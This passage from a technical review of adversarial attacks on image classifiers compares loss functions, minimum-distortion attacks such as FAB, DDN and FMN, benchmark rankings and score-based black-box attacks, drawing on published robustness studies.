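The two-stage attack lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.1 points more on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet than the better of its two component losses. Adding a third stage with DLR helped little. Switching only between the margin loss and DLR changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points compared with the margin loss alone, so switching helps only if the two losses differ enough. DLR alone was weaker than the margin loss on all 25 models, but none of these models came from the four training methods on which DLR led in 2020.

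On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, the attack worked better when it started with cross-entropy and finished with the margin loss than in the reverse order. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy first raises the scores of many wrong classes, and the margin loss then concentrates on the one with the highest score. Antoniou and colleagues observed that the steps of a single-loss attack become short and local, and that the image moves further again when the attack switches to a different loss.

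Much of the two-stage attack's gain comes from trying two losses. In another CIFAR-10 test, the researchers ran each loss separately for 50 steps from the original image and counted a success if either run succeeded. On average, this beat the better single loss with 100 steps by 0.77 points, and the two-stage attack beat that same single loss by 1.05. Starting the margin stage from the cross-entropy result therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement.

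The margin loss can fail where cross-entropy succeeds, as in a small linear model with three classes and two-dimensional inputs. Class 1 is correct, and class 2 scores higher than class 3, but the boundary with class 2 is 0.72 away and the boundary with class 3 is only 0.50 away. The margin attack moves towards class 2 and gets stuck, while cross-entropy also raises class 3's score and reaches that class. The paper sets the distortion limit at 0.4, which is too small for any attack to succeed with the printed numbers, but the example works as described with a limit of 0.6. Robey constructs the opposite case, in which the margin loss finds an adversarial example and cross-entropy doesn't.

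Antoniou and colleagues also suggest that margin decomposition works because it switches losses, not because it separates two logits with unequal gradients. With the same step-size schedule, their three-stage attack was stronger than margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. This is reasonable evidence for ordinary robust models, but the test did not include the defences where margin decomposition had made the largest difference.

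*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses at once: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a modified cross-entropy and four formulas that automated searches found. The attack keeps a small set of altered versions of the image. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any version achieves, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. Smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum make the objective differentiable.

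Guo and colleagues report that this attack beats eight separate single-loss attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that a version with three well-chosen losses also does well. One weakness is that the losses have equal weight although their scales differ. A loss with naturally low values can therefore control the objective for reasons unrelated to how close the image is to being misclassified.

### The probability margin

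Xie and colleagues combine the two kinds of loss in a single formula. Let r be the wrong class with the highest probability. The attacker maximises the probability margin:

p_r − p_y

Like the logit gap, it changes sign exactly where the label changes. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇(p_r − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_r · ∇(log p_r)

The first gradient on the right is the one used in an untargeted cross-entropy attack, which lowers the probability of the correct class. The second is the one used in a targeted cross-entropy attack toward class r. If both weights were 1 instead of p_y and p_r, the sum would be ∇(Z_r − Z_y), the gradient of the ordinary margin loss. The two margin losses therefore differ only in how they weight these two gradients.

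These weights change which classes the attack raises. In terms of logits, the probability margin raises the strongest rival, r, with weight p_r(1 + p_y − p_r) and every other wrong class j with weight p_j(p_y − p_r). The table shows the strongest rival's share of the total upward push.

| Probability of correct class, strongest rival, all others | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Logit margin |
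|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 58% | 97% | 100% |

When the model is confident in the correct class, the probability margin acts like cross-entropy with the most likely wrong class counted twice. As that class's probability approaches the correct class's, the loss begins to act like the logit margin. This shift from many wrong classes to one follows the order that worked best when Antoniou and colleagues switched losses, but it happens gradually.

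The probability margin fixes some failures of the other losses but not all. In the earlier ten-class linear model, where cross-entropy moves away from the only error, the probability margin moves towards it. In the three-class model above, with a limit of 0.6, it gets stuck near class 2, as the logit margin does.

### Results on 29 robust models

Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin loss on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models: 10 for CIFAR-10, 8 for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. The L∞ limit was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. With both PGD and APGD, the probability margin gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model.

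Its advantage grew with the number of classes. Under APGD, its average lead over the best of the other three losses was 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, 0.52 on CIFAR-100 and 1.22 on ImageNet. Under PGD, the ImageNet lead was 1.31.

Under APGD, the logit margin was stronger than cross-entropy by 0.8 to 5.3 points on the 18 CIFAR models, but this lead did not hold on ImageNet. Cross-entropy was stronger on three of the 11 ImageNet models under PGD and six under APGD. On Swin-L, a large vision transformer, APGD left 59.25% accuracy with cross-entropy, 59.63% with the logit margin and 57.85% with the probability margin.

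The next table shows robust accuracy averaged over the 11 ImageNet models. MIFPE is cross-entropy with rescaled logits, and every attack except AutoAttack ran for 100 steps.

| Attack | Loss | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 56.66% |
| PGD | DLR | 56.25% |
| PGD | Logit margin | 55.63% |
| PGD | Probability margin | 54.28% |
| PGD | MIFPE | 54.22% |
| PGD | Alternating losses | 53.85% |
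| Margin decomposition | Logit margin | 53.93% |
| Margin decomposition | Probability margin | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | Several | 53.54% |

One model that mixes two classifiers accounts for much of cross-entropy's poor average. Without that model, cross-entropy trails the logit margin by only about 0.4 points.

In the table, alternating losses and MIFPE each beat plain PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. Alternating losses also beat plain PGD with cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on all 29 models, which gives that method an independent replication. No other team appears to have repeated the comparison for the probability margin yet.

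Changing the loss also helps less when the rest of the attack is strong. In plain PGD, switching from the logit margin to the probability margin lowered average ImageNet accuracy by 1.35 points. In margin decomposition, which optimizes one part of the loss in its early steps, the same switch lowered it by 0.27 points.

The full attack, margin decomposition with the probability margin, came within 0.12 points of AutoAttack on average across the 29 models and took far less time. On one ImageNet model, it took 718 seconds, while AutoAttack took 22,328. PGD with the logit margin took 742 seconds, so the new loss did not noticeably increase the running time. According to the paper's text, the full attack beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but the paper's results show two wins and a tie.

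Adding targeted APGD to this attack reduced accuracy to 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time. A combination of 17 attacks reduced accuracy further. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, the resulting accuracy was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's, but on the tenth, which also mixes classifiers, it was 0.99 points below. AutoAttack's accuracy figures are therefore usually close to the lowest that current attacks can achieve, though they can still overstate robustness.

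### Why the probability margin beats the logit margin

The most likely reason for the probability margin's advantage is that it can raise the scores of several wrong classes before focusing on one. That would explain why its advantage is largest on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong classes, and why cross-entropy followed by the logit margin works so well.

The advantage should then disappear when the attack tries each target separately, and the evidence suggests it does. Xie and colleagues added targeted APGD to their attack, using the probability margin, DLR or the logit margin as its loss. Across the ten CIFAR-10 models, the choice of loss changed the combined accuracy by at most 0.06 points. However, all three combinations included the same original attack, which may hide some of the difference.

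In targeted tests by Gao and colleagues, the plain logit difference beat six other scalings, which fits this too, although they had argued that p_y − p_t, where t is one chosen wrong class, measures an adversarial example better than p_y alone. With a fixed target, the attack has less need to act on the other classes.

### Why did a similar loss fail in 2017?

In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 comparison, a hinge on the difference between two probabilities failed on 56% of the images. Until an attack succeeds, this hinge has the same slope as the unthresholded difference, so its flat region can't explain why it failed while the unthresholded difference works. Four other differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

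The distortion penalty is probably the most important factor. The slope of the probability hinge grows so much between the starting image and the boundary that no fixed penalty weight c suits both. A fixed-budget attack has no distortion term, so no penalty offsets the hinge's gradient, even where that gradient is weak.

PGD's sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size, also help, but they can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues repeated their test on six models using Adam instead of sign steps, with a tanh function to keep each change within the limit. The probability margin was still stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all six, although it was about a point weaker than with sign steps.

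That test resembles the 2017 attack, which also used Adam and a tanh substitution. Adam rescales gradients too, but in the 2017 attack it rescaled the sum of the loss and the distortion term, which left the balance between them unchanged. The contrast suggests that removing the distortion term matters more than taking the sign of the gradient.

The models also differ, because Xie and colleagues tested only adversarially trained ones, which are usually less confident. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes. The formula implies that if every wrong class's probability rounds to zero, the gradient of the probability margin is also zero, and sign steps can't recover it. The loss should therefore fail on the Atzmon network with its original logits, as cross-entropy does. Testing this would show how much the good results depend on the choice of models.

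Finally, the 2017 attack had to reach a randomly chosen target class, which may start with a far smaller probability than the most likely wrong class. The probability hinge failed less often in the untargeted 2016 test, but it still failed on 22% of images, so the choice of target can explain only part of its failures.

### The losses in use on RobustBench

RobustBench still scores models with AutoAttack, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes. AutoAttack's gradient attacks under a fixed distortion limit use the losses chosen in 2020, untargeted cross-entropy and targeted DLR. The standard test includes neither the probability margin nor alternating losses.

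Other papers from 2026 follow the same practice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses RobustBench as its reference for the state of the field. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per model, and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings and varied attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes combinations of minimum-distortion attacks for robustness testing, and reports AutoAttack's results with budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 queries.

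Because AutoAttack takes so long, some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cuts each run from 100 steps to 40. The accuracies it reports are about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. Xie and colleagues' full attack takes about 3% of AutoAttack's time, and its average gap from AutoAttack is roughly a quarter as large.

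## How do newer attacks search for the smallest distortion?

Newer attacks control the distortion during a single run instead of repeating the attack with different penalty weights. Some estimate where the decision boundary is and project the image onto it. Others shrink the allowed distortion after each success and enlarge it after each failure. On ordinary networks, newer attacks need 100 to 1,000 gradient calculations to match the L2 distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs tens of thousands.

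Most newer attacks still use the logit gap, but they rarely rely on a flat region in the loss to stop pushing the input further into the wrong class. The table compares the main designs with the original.

| Attack | Loss | What keeps the image near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Hinge | Flat region of the loss |
| DeepFool | Logit gap to each wrong class | The attack ends at the first error |
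| FAB | Logit gap to each wrong class | Projection onto the estimated boundary |
| MarginAttack | Logit gap with a small offset | Steps sized to reach the boundary |
| DDN | Cross-entropy | Rule for changing the distortion limit |
| FMN | Logit gap, no threshold | Rule for changing the distortion limit |
| ALMA | Logit ratio, similar to DLR | Weight adjusted during the run |
| σ-zero | Hinge, κ = 0 | Flat region, plus a rule that removes small changes |

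### DeepFool and FAB: projecting onto an estimated boundary

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated decision boundary at each step and stops once the image is misclassified. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image, not from the original, so any sideways movement in an early step remains in the final distortion.

Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the current one is at (0.8, 0.6), and the estimated boundary is the line where the first coordinate is 1. DeepFool moves to (1, 0.6), which is 1.17 from the original. The point on the line nearest to the original is (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

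Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, corrected this drift. Their attack, FAB, works as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to each wrong class's boundary and choose the nearest, as DeepFool does.
2. Project both the current image and the original onto that boundary, keeping every pixel within its valid range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. The original's projection gets more weight when the current image is far from the boundary, up to a cap of 10% on small images.
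4. If the label has changed, store the image, then move it a tenth of the way back to the original.
5. Repeat from line 1. At the end, search the line between the best image and the original for a closer crossing point.

In the example, line 3 without the overshoot gives (1, 0.54), and later rounds reduce the sideways error further. Multiplying the logits by a constant scales the gap and its gradient by the same factor, so FAB's result stays the same. The attack also has no step size to tune. However, it needs the gradient of every class's logit, which is slow to compute with 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also wrote a version that follows one wrong class at a time.

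The table compares FAB with a Carlini and Wagner attack that used 40 search rounds and 10,000 iterations. It gives each attack's mean L2 distortion over the images on which that attack succeeded.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
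| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack perform almost equally well on three of the four networks. The exception is the MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, which is known for gradient masking. At an L2 limit of 2, the Carlini and Wagner attack left the network with 64.4% accuracy, a single run of FAB left it with 15.6%, and FAB with 100 restarts left it with 0.2%. Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success there to its use of the gradient's direction and not the gradient's size.

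With ten restarts, FAB took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 944 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. With 100 restarts it took 1,613 seconds, so adding restarts to make FAB more reliable can make it slower than the older attack.

### MarginAttack: two alternating moves

MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, separates the two goals that the penalty method adds together. Its restoration move uses the linear estimate to step towards the boundary, much as DeepFool does. Its projection move then brings the image closer to the original. For L2, the projection move follows a direction that leaves the logit gap unchanged to first order. From (1, 0.6) in the example above, it would move the image down the line towards (1, 0).

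The attack checks every wrong class in its first 10 restoration moves, because the wrong class with the highest score may not have the nearest boundary. The last 20 moves are restoration moves, so that the attack finishes with a misclassified image. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a local optimum if it gets close enough to one and the boundary there doesn't curve too sharply.

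The experiments measured how many images each attack could make the network misclassify within a given L2 distance. The table shows one distance per dataset, with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST, 1.41 | CIFAR-10, 0.10 | ImageNet, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 52.6% | 66.3% |
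| Carlini and Wagner, 3 search rounds | 62.7% | 71.6% | not tested |
| Carlini and Wagner, 5 search rounds | 63.1% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10 search rounds | 63.2% | 71.8% | not tested |
| MarginAttack | 66.3% | 73.9% | 74.9% |

MarginAttack used ten random starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which may explain part of its lead there. On ImageNet it used only one, and its success rate was still 3.9 percentage points higher.

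Increasing the older attack's search rounds from three to ten raised its success by at most half a point in these columns but roughly tripled its running time. In a speed test with 200 steps per round, ten rounds took 350 seconds for a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images, while a single MarginAttack run of 200 moves took 51 seconds.

### DDN: a moving limit with cross-entropy

Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, is an L2 attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2018. It uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the size of the change separately:

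1. Start with no perturbation and a limit ε of 1.
2. Add a step of set length to the perturbation δ, in the direction that raises the correct class's cross-entropy.
3. If the image before this step fooled the network, multiply ε by 0.95. Otherwise, multiply it by 1.05.
4. Rescale δ to a length of exactly ε, clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to whole brightness levels.
5. Return to line 2. After the last step, return the closest successful image.

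Once the image is crossing back and forth over the boundary, one success and one failure multiply the limit ε by 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, so ε slowly shrinks while the direction improves. At the 5% rate, 100 successive reductions take ε from 1 to about 0.006, which is small enough to find a change of one brightness level in one pixel.

DDN avoids the usual faults of cross-entropy in a penalty attack. The loss has no upper bound, but this doesn't matter because the predicted label decides whether ε shrinks. DDN also rescales every gradient to length 1, whatever its original size. The attack can still stall if the gradient rounds to exactly zero.

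Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same designs as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was Inception V3. The short version of the hinge attack used a fixed c, which they tuned for each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, full | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 |
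| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, short | 99.4% | 1.59 | 100 |
| MNIST | DDN | 100% | 1.46 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, full | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, short | 99.8% | 0.173 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 0.150 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, full | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, short | 100% | 0.986 | 48 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |

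With 100 gradient calculations, DDN's average distortion was within 5% of the full attack's on MNIST and lower than the full attack's on the other two datasets. Running DDN for 1,000 steps lowered its averages further, to 1.42, 0.148 and 0.362 on the three datasets.

DeepFool also did surprisingly well on ImageNet. It succeeded on 98.5% of the images, with an average distortion of 0.380 and 41 gradient calculations. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test, also on ImageNet, DeepFool's distortion was almost three times that of their own attack. The two teams used different implementations of DeepFool, so a comparison with "DeepFool" or "the Carlini and Wagner attack" depends heavily on whose code the researchers ran.

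A fixed c can work poorly for targeted attacks. When the target was the hardest label for each MNIST image, the short hinge attack succeeded only 31.7% of the time. DDN always succeeded in 100 steps, with an average distortion of 2.60, compared with 2.54 for the full hinge attack.

### FMN: the same idea with the logit gap

DDN's rescaling in line 4 suits L2 but works poorly for other distances, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, therefore designed FMN, which works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It replaces cross-entropy with the plain logit gap m, and its two alternating steps are:

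- **Limit:** Until the first success, set ε to the current distortion plus m / ‖∇m‖, the estimated distance to the boundary. After that, shrink ε by a small percentage when the image is misclassified and enlarge it when it isn't.
- **Perturbation:** Take a step that lowers m. If the perturbation is now larger than ε, project it back to the limit. Otherwise, leave its size alone.

For distances other than L2, the estimate uses a different measure of the gradient's size. Both the step length and the percentage shrink during the run, which reduces the swings across the boundary. The gap has no threshold, so each perturbation step pushes toward the most confident error the current limit allows. FMN stays near the boundary only because the limit keeps shrinking after a success.

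Pintor and colleagues gave each L2 attack about 1,000 forward passes per run and chose the best settings for every image. The table shows each attack's median L2 distortion and, in brackets, the number of passes it needed to get within 10% of its final value.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 (110) | 1.45 (14) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
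| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.22 (799) | 1.36 (60) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 (67) | 0.66 (18) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled data | 0.74 (39) | 0.72 (28) | 0.73 (20) | 0.69 (23) |

FMN found the smallest changes on these four networks, though its lead was small on all but the second. On a fourth MNIST network, trained with a different robust method, DDN did better, at 0.79 against FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that flat regions and noisy gradients near the original images slow FMN's first steps.

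The test was also repeated with the same settings for all images. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the hinge attack's median distortion rose by 28%, to 0.86, while DDN's rose to 0.66 and FMN's to 0.67. The newer attacks therefore need both shorter runs and less tuning. FMN still has settings to choose, but *HO-FMN* (2024) chooses them automatically. It also starts with no distortion limit, so its first steps can search freely.

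### ALMA: adjusting the weight during the run

ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks) adjusts the weight on the classification term during the attack. In the classical augmented Lagrangian method, the attacker minimises the objective, raises the weight if the constraint is violated or lowers it if there is slack, and repeats.

The earlier linear example, with m = 4 − 2t and the boundary at t = 2, shows how this finds the right weight. Start with a weight λ of 0, and minimise

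t² + ½ · max(λ + m, 0)²

The minimum is at t = 1.33, where the gap is still 1.33, so the attacker adds 1.33 to λ. The next minima are at 1.78, 1.93 and 1.98, and λ rises through the same values towards 2, the smallest weight at which the hinge penalty works in this example. The attacker finds this weight without a binary search. The squared term alone would leave the minimum short of the boundary, but the growing λ moves it the rest of the way.

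Rony and colleagues found in 2020 that the classical method takes too much computation for attacks, because it solves a complete minimisation each time before it changes the weight. ALMA instead updates the perturbation and the weight together, smooths the weight with a moving average, and adapts the step size to the distance in use. It works with L1, L2 and measures with no simple projection, such as colour difference, structural similarity and LPIPS, which compares images by a network's internal features.

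### σ-zero: counting changed pixels

The L0 distance jumps by 1 whenever a pixel value changes at all, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero instead counts each change δ_i as δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), where σ is a small constant. This fraction is 0 for an unchanged pixel value, close to 1 for a clearly changed one, and varies smoothly in between.

σ-zero adds a smooth count of the changed input features to a hinge with κ = 0. It also resets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure. The hinge has the same stopping point as Carlini and Wagner's, and the threshold adjustment resembles the feedback rules in DDN and FMN.

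### The AttackBench ranking

Each of these papers used its own networks, code and budget. AttackBench tests every attack on the same networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It records the best adversarial image found within that budget, even if the attack's own code would return a worse one. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit this budget.

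The benchmark's optimality score compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image. It starts from a curve of robust accuracy against the distortion limit. The area under this curve is the average distortion that the attack needs, counting an image the network already gets wrong as zero. Let ρ be the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the limit at which the combined best attack reaches zero accuracy, A the attack's area up to ε₀ and A* the combined attack's area. The score is

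(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A = 0.72 and A* = 0.60, the score is 1.08/1.20, or 90%. Here, an attack with 20% more distortion than the best scores only ten points lower, so small differences in score can correspond to larger differences in distortion.

The table shows L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks for one of the stronger implementations of each attack. The last column is the average across the five networks.

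| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 96.4% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
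| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 40.6% |

The hinge attack ranks in the middle for L2 distortion. On the first two networks it is only about two points behind DDN, despite its shortened search. Most of its deficit comes from the certified and confidence-calibrated networks. ALMA is the best of these six attacks on the first two networks but is unreliable on the others. FAB and DeepFool nearly always fooled the discontinuous k-winners-take-all network, but their linear estimates led to changes far larger than necessary.

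DDN also ranked first for L2 on ImageNet. For L0, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet, with FMN second on both. For L∞, Croce and Hein's targeted APGD led on both datasets, although they designed it for a fixed budget. The L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. Inventors of DDN, FMN and σ-zero helped write the benchmark paper, so a replication by another team would be useful.

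### One name, many implementations

The software library can matter more than the attack. Averaged over the same five networks, the L2 hinge attack scores 81.8% in AdvLib, 78.6% in Foolbox, 78.3% in CleverHans, 69.4% in ART and 64.8% in TorchAttacks. This 17-point range is wider than the 11-point gap between DDN and the best version of the hinge attack. FMN varies even more, from 90.8% in AdvLib to 53.9% in Foolbox.

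Some differences between implementations have simple causes. ART's version of the hinge attack uses two backward passes when one would be enough, because it calculates the gradients of the two logits separately. The original code for APGD under L1 scored 90.9%, while ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to ART's five random starts, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller distortions.

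Some published scores don't fit the formula, however. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no gradient calculations, so it can't have attacked anything and should score 0, but its L2 scores range from 56% to 71%. Scores for other versions that fail on many images may also be too high, including those for the hinge attack in ART and TorchAttacks.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) drew practical lessons from the same runs and did no new ones. They name σ-zero, DDN, APGD and PDPGD as consistently the strongest attacks. PDPGD is another attack that adapts a weight during the run. They warn that a weak implementation of an attack could lead someone to certify a vulnerable model as robust, a growing concern now that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

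### Was it the loss or the search?

Most of the original attack's advantage came from its search. In the 2018 tests, reducing the hinge attack's gradient calculations from tens of thousands to 100 or fewer, while keeping the same loss, raised its mean distortion by 14% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 110% on ImageNet. In the 2017 comparison, replacing the hinge with targeted cross-entropy raised distortion by 25%, or possibly by as little as 3%.

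DDN also supports this conclusion. It uses the supposedly inferior loss, but its better step rule achieves nearly all the benefit of the long search. Much of that search was unnecessary even with the hinge, since three rounds did almost as well as ten in the MarginAttack tests. The hinge mattered to the penalty method because it let many values of c work, so attacks without a fixed c need it less.

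The choice of loss can still determine the result on some networks. For APGD on ImageNet under L2, AttackBench gives AdvLib's version 95.9% and the original code 36.2%, and Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib's version uses DLR while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 the original scores about two points higher. A cleaner test would run DDN or FMN with each loss and change nothing else.

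## How is the margin used when only the model's scores can be seen?

An attacker who sees only a model's probabilities can still compute the logit gap, because it equals the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities. Some attacks estimate the gap's gradient from the scores the model returns for many images. Others change the image at random and keep the changes that lower the gap. In untargeted tests, the margin loss has mostly done better than cross-entropy, but leading targeted attacks use cross-entropy. A defender can disguise the gap by multiplying the logits by a random number, although an attacker should be able to cancel that number by using a ratio of logit differences.

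Researchers call these attacks score-based. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes them as generally stronger than attacks that use only the predicted label. Papers compare them by success rate within a query limit and by the number of queries used.

### The hinge on log-probabilities

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs logits and gradients, and a score-based attacker may have neither. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found substitutes for both. Their untargeted loss is

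max(log p_y − max_{i≠y} log p_i, −κ)

They present it as a new loss inspired by the hinge, but it is the same function. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = Z_i − log Σ_j exp(Z_j)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log p_y − log p_i = Z_y − Z_i

Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. In a two-class model whose logits differ by 10, the probabilities are about 0.99995 and 0.00005. If a change to the image lowers the logit gap by 0.1, the difference in log-probabilities also falls by 0.1, but the difference in probabilities falls by only about 0.00001.

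Such small differences matter because ZOO estimates the gradient by subtracting two nearly equal losses. For pixel i, where e_i stands for a change to that pixel alone, the estimate is

(f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h, with h = 0.0001

Suppose the gap in this example has a slope of 0.5 at that pixel. Between the two queries, the gap then changes by 0.0001, and the difference in probabilities changes by about 9 × 10⁻⁹. That change is too small for 32-bit numbers close to 1, so the computer would usually store the same value for both queries and estimate a gradient of zero. The log-probabilities would still show the change.

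ZOO uses two queries to estimate the gradient for each pixel value. An image for the Inception-v3 network has 268,203 pixel values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates 128 values at a time, and on large images it first searches for a coarse pattern, such as one of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to full size. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO is as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack but takes longer.

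### Keeping or rejecting a random change

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without gradients altogether. Their L∞ attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the shift in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε.
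3. Query the model and compute the gap m.
4. If m is lower than the best value so far, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Return to line 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

*BlackboxBench* (2023) writes the general objective of score-based attacks as a hinge with κ = 0, while *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the gap without a hinge and stops once it is negative. The two are equivalent in a random search, because the attack stops at the first error, before the hinge's flat region can affect the search.

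Line 4 depends only on the order of the loss values. Replacing m with 100m or m³ would not change its decisions, so multiplying all the logits by a fixed positive number makes no difference. With three or more classes, cross-entropy can rank images differently than the gap does, so an attack that uses cross-entropy may keep different changes.

On ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image, using 73 queries on average. Much of this efficiency comes from changing pixels in a square. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average rose to 339.

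Square Attack also gets around gradient masking. On an MNIST network trained to keep its logits small, one run of PGD reduced accuracy to 70.6%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%.

### Margin loss against cross-entropy

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) directly compares the two losses in Square Attack, on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 15,000 queries. It also tests a method that picks the leading wrong class early in the attack and then targets it.

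| Loss | Success | Mean iterations | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, early target | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin, early target | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, so the cross-entropy median is low partly because attacks using that loss failed on the hard images. Untargeted cross-entropy improves whenever the correct class's probability falls, whichever wrong classes gain from it. Choosing one target removes nearly all of cross-entropy's disadvantage but doesn't help the margin loss, which already follows the leading wrong class. The margin loss can be computed from probabilities using the identity above, although *Opportunistic Target Selection* argues that its method is still needed because the margin loss requires logits. The method is therefore most useful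 where a service returns only a ranking of the classes.

The difference was smaller in an older test. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) attacked Inception-v3 on ImageNet using evolution strategies, which generate random candidates and then search around the better ones. They set an L∞ limit of 0.05 and allowed up to 10,000 queries. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries when the attack divided the image into a grid of tiles and changed each tile as a unit, using their setting of 50 tiles.

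| Search method | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy, one candidate at a time | 97.3%, 510 | 98.8%, 347 |
| CMA, which learns how changes combine | 99.2%, 630 | 99.4%, 491 |
| Diagonal CMA, a simpler version | 98.7%, 623 | 99.2%, 528 |
| Diagonal CMA, changes of ±ε only | 97.4%, 485 | 98.0%, 510 |

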